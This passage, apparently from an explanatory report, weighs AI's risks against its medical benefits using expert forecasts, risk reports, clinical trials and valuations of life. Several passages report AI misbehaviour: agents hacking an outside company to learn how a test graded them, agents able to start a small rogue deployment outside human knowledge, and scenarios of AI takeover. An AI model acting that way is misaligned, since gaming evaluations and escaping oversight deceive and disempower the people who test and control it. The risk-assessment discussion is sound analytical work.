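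|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes rapid progress as raising the risk roughly fivefold, which is accurate for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Someone who considers the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at about 6 percent.

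The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

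Some of the highest recent estimates come from individuals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the three-year risk close to 50 percent if AI companies do not act. A steady risk of 10 percent a year would total about 27 percent over three years. If the first year's risk were 10 percent, reaching 50 percent would require a risk of about 25 percent in each of the next two years.

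Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three unless the industry slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his 10 percent estimate implies about a 30 percent chance of takeover once it exists. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, are more pessimistic. They expect human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues 2025, *The Problem*). Their forecast is conditional, because governments could still prevent companies from building it.

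*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. Their answers add little evidence, since the models were trained on text in which people discuss these same estimates.

### Why skeptics expect much less

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the skeptics' estimate of 0.12 percent.

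Skeptics often expect society to react before a catastrophe happens. Some forecasters on the institute's 2026 panel thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, find support for this in the year's cyber incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked an outside company to find out how a test was grading them. The agents did little damage and were bad at hiding their tracks, but the public still reacted fiercely.

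Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the idea that an AI agent outside human control is inherently catastrophic. They argue that it still needs a way to do harm, such as breaking into computers or obtaining a pathogen, and that people can defend against each of these. They put more faith in limiting what agents can do, whatever their goals, than in giving every agent the right goals. For example, a company that cannot tell whether an agent is trustworthy can still deny it internet access.

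These are good reasons to doubt that one misbehaving system would lead directly to extinction. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. The early warnings came partly because the agents were incompetent, so more capable agents may not produce any. A biological attack might also come without warning, since the first clear sign could be an epidemic.

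### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

AI can answer difficult biology questions, but making a biological weapon also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested how much chatbots help beginners with laboratory tasks related to virology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with chatbots or with only ordinary internet resources. About 5 percent of those with chatbots and 7 percent of those without completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain.

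The chatbot users did slightly better on most individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a meaningful one. It also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about the much stronger models available now.

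In October 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI helps people with dangerous biology. He added that it had blocked attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These attempts show that some people want such help, but they don't show that the models would have enabled them to succeed. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August, Anthropic disclosed that a filter meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

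Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic are more specific than those of an AI takeover. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists about the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, deliberately or by accident. The median answer was 0.3 percent without further advances in AI and 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test in 2025 suggested that it already had.

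The specialists thought that AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent. By these estimates, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk without these measures, which implies at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. With them, it adds 0.1 points, which implies at least 100.

### What tests show about losing control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2025 Anthropic rated the risk that misalignment in its models would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible" (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In August 2026 it raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very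 unlikely to have severe misalignment that testers missed, and that safeguards would probably stop some of the harm.

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main protection, a low rating for July's models is weak evidence about the risk from the models of 2027.

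The review was also fairly light, because METR based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had far more access for a November review of the danger that AI could automate research and so advance faster than people can make it safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low. But METR thinks the models had plausibly crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

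METR has also examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected this to become easier for agents within months. Any company could have withdrawn from the study without the public finding out, so companies with worse results may not always take part.

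Tests like these are better evidence than a survey answer, but they do not produce a probability. A "low" risk could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also points out that there is no agreed way to test whether a capable AI system would try to escape human control, and that training may have just taught models to do well on existing tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

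### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than average, and the organizers had changed the question slightly. Specialists are self-selected too. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd is unlikely to spend a career studying it, so a survey of specialists will tend to give a high figure. A survey of people who have hardly thought about the problem may give a low figure for an equally poor reason.

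The available record of past accuracy does not show whether to trust superforecasters or specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well in the institute's 2022 tournament, based on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025. Even a clear difference would not have settled whom to trust, because skill at predicting events three years ahead may not carry over to an unprecedented event that could be decades away.

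Published estimates can also misrepresent the question that people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from its expert panel after a critic noticed that one question had involved predicting how other people would judge AI's progress, rather than the progress itself. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has called 10 percent over 20 years a reasonable number, and has also said that he thinks the risk is more than 50 percent. The second statement gave no time limit, so the two may be consistent, but a list that quotes only one of them is misleading.

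Forecasters who agree about the technology can also give different estimates because they disagree about what governments will do. Suppose two forecasters both think the risk is 20 percent if governments do nothing and 2 percent if they enforce strict limits. One is 90 percent sure that governments will act and gives an overall risk of 3.8 percent. The other puts that chance at 10 percent and gives 18.2 percent. Neither overall estimate shows the 18-percentage-point reduction that both forecasters expect from the limits, which is the figure someone needs when deciding whether to support them.

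Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to judge afterwards because they can change the outcome. If a high estimate persuades governments to act and they prevent a catastrophe, the forecaster may look foolish for having predicted one.

### What range to use

No single probability suits every cost estimate, because the events and periods differ. These ranges are judgments based on the studies above, not statistical confidence intervals:

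| Event | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent loss of human control because of AI, by 2100 | 0.1 percent | 3 percent | 20 percent |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of people, by 2030 | 0.01 percent | 0.3 percent | 1 percent |
| Extra chance per year, because of AI, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.1 percent | 0.5 percent | 1.2 percent |

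The middle values are the least certain. Someone who finds Christiano's argument convincing should use much higher figures for the next few years, and even a reader who doubts it should check whether a conclusion still holds if the risk is 10 percent. The 2026 panel made its forecasts before most of that year's incidents and fastest advances in AI, which is a reason to give more weight to its estimates for rapid progress.

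A reader who cannot decide between the skeptics and the worried experts should average their probabilities, weighted by how likely each group is to be right. With 90 percent confidence in the skeptics' 0.12 percent and 10 percent in the worried group's 20 percent, the average is about 2.1 percent, more than 17 times the skeptics' estimate. To bring the average below 0.5 percent, the reader would have to be about 98 percent sure that the skeptics are right.

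The probability used in a cost estimate also has to match the harm being valued. The 3 percent in the table covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. If half of those outcomes would kill everyone, the estimate should use 1.5 percent for extinction and value the loss of control separately. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual share, and most surveys combine both outcomes in a single question.

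## How large the health gains are and who receives them

The argument that delaying AI would lead to avoidable deaths depends on forecasts of what future AI could do for medicine. Evidence from existing systems is more modest. AI has helped radiologists find more cancers, and in one randomized trial it reduced deaths in hospital. Drugs designed with AI have reached the last stage of testing. But most studies don't measure deaths, so estimates of lives saved usually have to assume how many deaths are prevented by earlier detection or better care.

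### Trials in screening and clinics

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and selected which X-rays needed a second reader. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

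A better test of screening is how many cancers it misses. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed within about two years of a clear screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher.

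For every 100,000 women, AI found about 140 extra cancers, but only about 21 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening would have caught some of them, and others might never have done any harm, so treating them would only hurt the patient. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but only later screening rounds and death records can show whether the panel is right.

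If catching a cancer at screening saves a life one time in ten, 21 fewer missed cancers per 100,000 women would save about two lives. At $10 million per life, that is worth roughly $200 per woman screened, probably far more than the software costs. However, the number of lives saved could be zero.

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients usually see a clinical officer with three years of training. In a 2025 trial at 16 clinics, about half of the officers used AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes. One officer credits the tool with helping her notice an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed (Michigan Public, 2026).

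Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients treated with AI support and 2.0 percent of those treated without it. These raw figures are misleading because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the AI patients but 9 percent of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Only six patients in the trial died, and detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

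The tool did improve the officers' diagnoses and treatment plans, as experts judged them from the notes. The experts also reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92 percent as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Yet the officers fully followed only about 20 percent and rejected 23 percent, and the experts thought most of their decisions about the advice were unjustified. Some of the possible benefit was probably lost as a result. Computing cost 4 cents per patient, or about $8 per failure prevented if AI really prevented five failures per 1,000 patients. If the effect were a tenth as large, the computing cost would be about $80 per failure prevented, which would still be cheap.

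*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warns doctors about hospital patients at high risk of dying. Among the trial's 15,965 patients, 3.6 percent of the group with alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3 percent of the other group, or about one fewer death per 143 patients. The plausible reduction in the death rate ranges from 1 to 30 percent, so a second trial could find a much smaller benefit. The cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that the alerts typically led to intensive care, but that nobody knows exactly how they prevented deaths.

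Larger reductions have come from weaker studies. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent with an early-warning system. The raw figures imply a 24 percent fall in the odds of death, but adjusting for how ill the patients were reduces this to 18 percent. Because the study was not a randomized trial, other changes at the hospitals may explain part of that remaining fall.

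### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In an early trial of only 71 patients, side effects were about as common with the drug as with a placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025).

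After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose of rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for the lung disease IPF, could breathe out 98 milliliters more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less (PharmaShots, *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*). Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

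In July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a final-stage trial of rentosertib that will follow about 320 patients for a year. If half of them take a placebo and 10 percent of that group die, there will be 16 deaths in the placebo group. If the drug prevented a quarter of deaths, there would be 12 in the treated group, and chance could easily produce a difference of four. The trial can therefore show whether rentosertib protects the lungs, but probably not whether it helps patients live longer.

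Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed with AI, is closer to the market. It cleared the skin completely in about 30 percent of patients in two late-stage trials and later beat a rival pill, Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda looks to 2026 FDA filing for its Sotyktu rival zasocitinib* reports that the company planned to seek US approval from fiscal year 2026. Psoriasis rarely kills, so the benefit is mostly comfort, and only the improvement over Sotyktu counts as a gain. AI's share of that gain is smaller if chemists would have found a similar molecule a few years later without AI.

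### Simulated patients

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has the most striking results but has had the least contact with patients. In a study that *Science* published in October 2026, the system and a group of physicians worked through 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They started with little information and had to ask questions and order tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians were right 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

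The physicians worked alone, so the study does not compare the system with a team of specialists. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains that if someone ordered a test the real patient never had, another program made up a plausible result. The journal's cases are also unusual because each has a serious diagnosis to find. Many patients in an ordinary clinic have nothing serious, and a doctor who looks too hard can order useless tests. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that in 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Better design may fix this, since a cheaper version of Microsoft's system scored 81 percent on the hard cases at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

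A large gain in accuracy can also save surprisingly few lives. Suppose the system raises correct diagnoses of emergencies from 47 to 80 per 100 patients. If doctors would have caught half of the additional 33 emergencies in time anyway, and the right treatment lowers the risk of death from 10 to 6 percent, the system saves 0.66 lives per 100 patients. That would still be an excellent result for a hospital, but no one has yet measured whether the system achieves it. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

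### Harm from chatbots and from relying on AI

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms may get much less help from it than its test scores suggest. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues gave volunteers written medical scenarios. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. Volunteers using the same chatbots did so in less than 35 percent, no better than those using other sources. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses this and similar research and advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care. The chatbots in the experiment are now old, but newer ones still depend on what users tell them.

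Doctors who use AI can also lose skills. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite Budzyń and colleagues' (2025) study of colonoscopies in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomized, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop.

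The best figures on how common mental health problems are among chatbot users come from OpenAI. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares equal about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many of these users would have been ill anyway and some may have found help through it.

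More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users have an average risk, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year without any effect from ChatGPT. A 1 percent change in that number, in either direction, would be 700 deaths a year, or $7 billion if each death is valued at $10 million. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to know whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides.

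A chatbot built for therapy can help people with depression. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults either to use one called Therabot or to wait. After four weeks, symptoms had fallen by about half among Therabot users with depression, considerably more than among those who waited. But researchers supervised Therabot's conversations, and waiting is a weak comparison, so the result provides little reassurance about general chatbots.

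### Why cures take longer than discoveries

If a new drug takes four years to discover, seven to test and one to approve, using AI to make discovery instant would cut the total from 12 years to eight. AI may do more by increasing the number of drugs that work. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs passed the first stage of trials, compared with about half of all drugs. Their success rate in the second stage was close to the usual one, though few had got that far. If success rates in the later stages stay the same, about 13 of every 100 drugs that enter trials would reach patients, instead of eight.

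The arithmetic supports Amodei's reply that much better drugs need smaller trials. Researchers need about 27,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10 to 9 percent, but only about 900 if the drug halves the rate to 5 percent. However, smaller trials are not necessarily shorter. Rentosertib's final trial has to follow each patient for a year however well the drug works.

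Regulators affect the timetable for new treatments more through the trials they require than through the time they take to review applications. The US Food and Drug Administration usually aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, and a program it started in 2025 aims for one or two months in priority cases. Reviews could be much faster, but even instant approval would save only about a year.

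Limited manufacturing capacity can also keep a drug that works from reaching patients. The weight-loss and diabetes drug semaglutide was in short supply in the United States from 2022 until early 2025. Optimists expect AI to improve factories and to design drugs that are easier to make. That is plausible for pills such as rentosertib and zasocitinib, but less so for treatments made from a patient's own cells.

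Biology is the hardest limit to remove. Amodei hopes that early signs in the body will show whether an anti-aging drug works, but such signs can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. AI might find more reliable signs, but researchers would still have to check them against deaths at least once.

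### What fewer deaths are worth

Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) that a permanent 1 percent fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to current and future Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. They calculated what people of each age would pay for a better chance of survival, then added up these amounts across the population and discounted future gains. In today's dollars, the $500 billion would be at least $800 billion.

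The $500 billion estimate is more cautious than it looks. About 550,000 Americans died of cancer in 2000, so a 1 percent fall would mean 5,500 fewer deaths a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, $500 billion is equivalent to $15 billion a year forever, or about $2.7 million per death avoided. This is well below $10 million, partly because cancer mostly kills older people, who have fewer years left to live.

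Breast screening shows how to use the estimate. Breast cancer causes about 7 percent of US cancer deaths. If AI permanently prevented 5 percent of those, total cancer deaths would fall by 0.35 percent:

- Lives saved: 0.35 × $500 billion = $175 billion
- Software, at $10 for each of 40 million screenings a year: $400 million a year, or $13 billion in total at a 3 percent discount rate
- Unneeded treatment: $560 million a year, or $19 billion in total
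- Net gain: $143 billion

The third line assumes that AI finds 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 screenings, as in Sweden, that a fifth of them would never have caused harm, and that each costs $50,000 to treat. The 5 percent is also an assumption. If AI prevented only 1 percent of breast cancer deaths, the $35 billion gain would barely exceed the $32 billion cost.

Amodei's forecast that cancer deaths will fall by 95 percent implies much larger gains. By Murphy and Topel's estimate, such a fall would be worth about $47 trillion, but AI's contribution is only the value of having it happen sooner. If the fall would have come in 50 years anyway and AI brings it about in ten, that contribution is about $25 trillion at the same discount rate. Curing several diseases at once would be worth more than the sum of curing each alone, because someone who survives cancer gains more if heart disease does not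 kill them soon afterwards.

### How much of the gain is external

Most of these trillions would be private gains to the patients themselves. The effects on other people can be negative. In the table's example, a drug gives a retired American one more healthy year, worth $250,000. The drug costs $5,000 to make and sells for $60,000 until the patent expires, then for $5,000 as a generic. The patient pays 10 percent of the price, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, pays the rest. During the extra year, the patient receives a $25,000 pension and $17,000 of other care.

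| Who gains or loses | Under patent | As a generic |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | +$244,000 | +$249,500 |
| Drug company | +$55,000 | $0 |
| Taxpayers, for the drug | −$54,000 | −$4,500 |
| Taxpayers, for the pension and other care | −$42,000 | −$42,000 |
| Total | +$203,000 | +$203,000 |

Society gains $203,000 either way, but taxpayers lose as much as $96,000. Taxpayers can gain if the patient is still working, because someone who earns $80,000 pays roughly $22,000 in payroll and income tax during an extra year, counting the employer's share. Drugs that prevent disability also help more than drugs that prolong it, because a healthy old person needs less care from relatives and the state.

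In this example, the cheaper generic does not raise the total per patient, because the company loses what Medicare and the patient save. But it helps people who could not afford the patented drug. The company that discovered the drug earns nothing from these later gains, which weakens its reason to look for new drugs. Philipson and Jena (2006), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, estimated that the companies behind HIV drugs kept about 5 percent of the drugs' total value.

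Published knowledge is the clearest external benefit. Google DeepMind has released AlphaFold's predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, and any laboratory can use them for free. Insilico's published results on its drug rentosertib also help rivals who want to block the same protein. Even if rentosertib failed, the results would help others avoid the same mistake.

Preventing contagious disease also benefits people who don't receive the treatment themselves. If a vaccine prevents 100 infections among the people who take it and 50 among people who do not, a third of the benefit is external. In his 2024 essay, Amodei predicts reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, and part of that gain would be external. But cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, the four problems he named to investors, hardly ever spread between people. AI that reduced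 the use of antibiotics would also protect others, by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria. In the Penda trial, spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, but feverish patients were about as likely as before to receive them. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, which would save money without slowing resistance.

AI could save the most lives in poor countries. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of treatable deaths in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. That is about 5 million deaths a year, according to the underlying study by Kruk and colleagues (2018). If AI advice prevented 1 percent of them, it would save 50,000 lives a year, over 100 times the estimated number of annual deaths from US data center pollution.

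Estimates based on willingness to pay would miss most of this gain. Income per person in Kenya is about a fortieth of that in the United States, so if the value placed on a life is proportional to income, preventing 40 deaths in Kenya counts the same as preventing one in the United States. Murphy and Topel's figures leave out Kenyans. A new drug priced at $60,000 will reach few of them before its patent expires, whereas a tool that costs 4 cents per patient could reach most clinics that have computers and a reliable connection.

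## How to weigh a small chance of extinction against likely gains

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about what to do. Suppose they are judging limits on AI that would cost Americans $1 trillion through slower growth and later cures. The limits would also lower the chance that AI kills everyone 20 years from now by 0.1 percentage points. On average, this would save 340,000 American lives, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each, or $1.9 trillion after discounting at 3 percent a year. The table shows how the result changes when they weigh the same facts differently.

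| Change in valuation | Benefit | Cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.9 trillion | $1 trillion | Yes |
| A life is worth $50,000 | $9 billion | $1 trillion | No |
| The discount rate is 7 percent | $880 billion | $1 trillion | No |
| The next ten generations count equally, with no discounting | $37 trillion | $1 trillion | Yes |
| The cost falls on people with half the average income, and their dollars count four times as much | $1.9 trillion | $4 trillion | No |

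### What a life is worth when everyone dies

The $50,000 comes from the US judge Richard Posner, who asked whether a particle accelerator was worth a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Posner based the figure on what people pay to avoid very unlikely deaths. It values 6 billion lives at $300 trillion, which Posner doubled to allow for future lives. At $10 million per life, the same lives would be valued at $60,000 trillion before any doubling.

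The figures can differ so much because the amount people will pay to avoid a risk is not proportional to its size. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may ignore a 1-in-a-billion chance, and few people have $10 million to spend on escaping certain death. The right figure therefore depends on how much a policy changes each person's risk. The limits in the example change it by 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the change researchers often ask about, according to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* At $10,000 per person, many Americans could still pay for it over 20 years, so $10 million per life seems reasonable here. It would not be a sensible price for preventing certain extinction, because the total would be $3,400 trillion, about 110 times what the United States produces in a year.

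The value of a statistical life also covers only a person's own death. Parents who want their children to survive lose more if everyone dies than if they alone die, so the figure is probably too low for valuing small changes in extinction risk.

### Discounting lives

At a discount rate of 5 percent, one life 500 years ago counts as much as 39 billion lives today. Leigh points out in the lecture published by the Australian Treasury that Christopher Columbus would at that rate be worth more than everyone now alive.

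It makes sense to discount future money because money invested today grows and people who will be richer later benefit less from an extra dollar. But richer people also pay more to avoid death, and US agencies raise the value of a statistical life as incomes grow. If that value rises by 2 percent a year, the benefit of the limits is $2.8 trillion at a discount rate of 3 percent and $1.3 trillion at 7 percent. The limits then pass at both rates, so their failure in the table is partly due to holding the value of a life fixed for 20 years.

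Some people also discount out of impatience, giving a death less weight only because it comes later. People may be free to treat their own lives this way, but such discounting is harder to defend as a rule for other people's lives.

### People who are not yet born

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. If only the people alive at the time count, the second war is about 1 percent worse. Parfit thought it was far worse, because it also prevents all later lives. That loss is enormous on the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the absence of people who never exist does not count as a loss.

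Suppose 8 trillion more people will live if humanity survives, a thousand times as many as are alive now. A policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves 8,000 lives on average if only living people count, and about 8 million if future people count too. If each life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $80 billion in the first case and $80 trillion in the second.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) observes that recent defenses of longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, all appeal to the future's astronomical scale. That argument needs a discount rate close to zero. At 3 percent a year, with generations of equal size 30 years apart, all future generations together are worth only 70 percent as much as the present one.

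Both views have consequences that many people reject. The total view implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. A strict person-affecting view can imply that there is nothing wrong with ruining the climate for people 200 years from now, if the policy responsible also changes who is born. Public opinion doesn't settle the matter either. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

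### Losses to people with less money

Jones uses a standard formula that implies an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis leaves out this difference. The difference matters most for displaced workers. In the earlier paralegal example, the firm saves $40,000 a year with AI, while the paralegal moves from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one. In dollars, society gains $25,000 a year.

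By Jones's formula, her loss counts as $20,000, because each dollar matters more as her income falls. If the $40,000 in savings goes to many shareholders who earn $240,000 each, it counts as $2,500, so society loses $17,500. If it goes to clients who earn about as much as she did, it counts in full, and society gains $20,000.

The same weights work badly for deaths. If the value of a life is proportional to income, preventing a death in Kenya counts a fortieth as much as preventing one in the United States, and applying the weights would make it count 40 times as much. It is simpler to give every life the same value and use weights only for money.

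### A case that does not need future generations

If a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is worth $80 trillion, a government could justify spending more than half of the world's yearly output on it. Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting. They say such a policy could mean cutting pensions and medical care, paying researchers to abandon slightly risky work, and building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley argue that it is unnecessary because ordinary benefit-cost analysis already justifies much more prevention than governments fund.

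They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. They then consider a ten-year US program of pandemic detection, vaccines, arms control and AI safety that would cost less than $400 billion and lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points:

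- American lives saved, on average: 181,500
- Value at $7 million per life: $1.27 trillion
- Value after discounting at 7 percent for ten years: $646 billion
- Part of this that goes to Americans already alive: about 80 percent, or $517 billion

The value of a life and the discount rate are both cautious assumptions, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgment. To achieve it, the program would have to remove about a twentieth of the risk if the risk is 1.85 percent per decade, or half if it is 0.2 percent. The AI part is easier to justify on its own because it would cost at most $10 billion, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

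Shulman and Thornley's argument about pandemics does not depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect the pandemic measures to cost.

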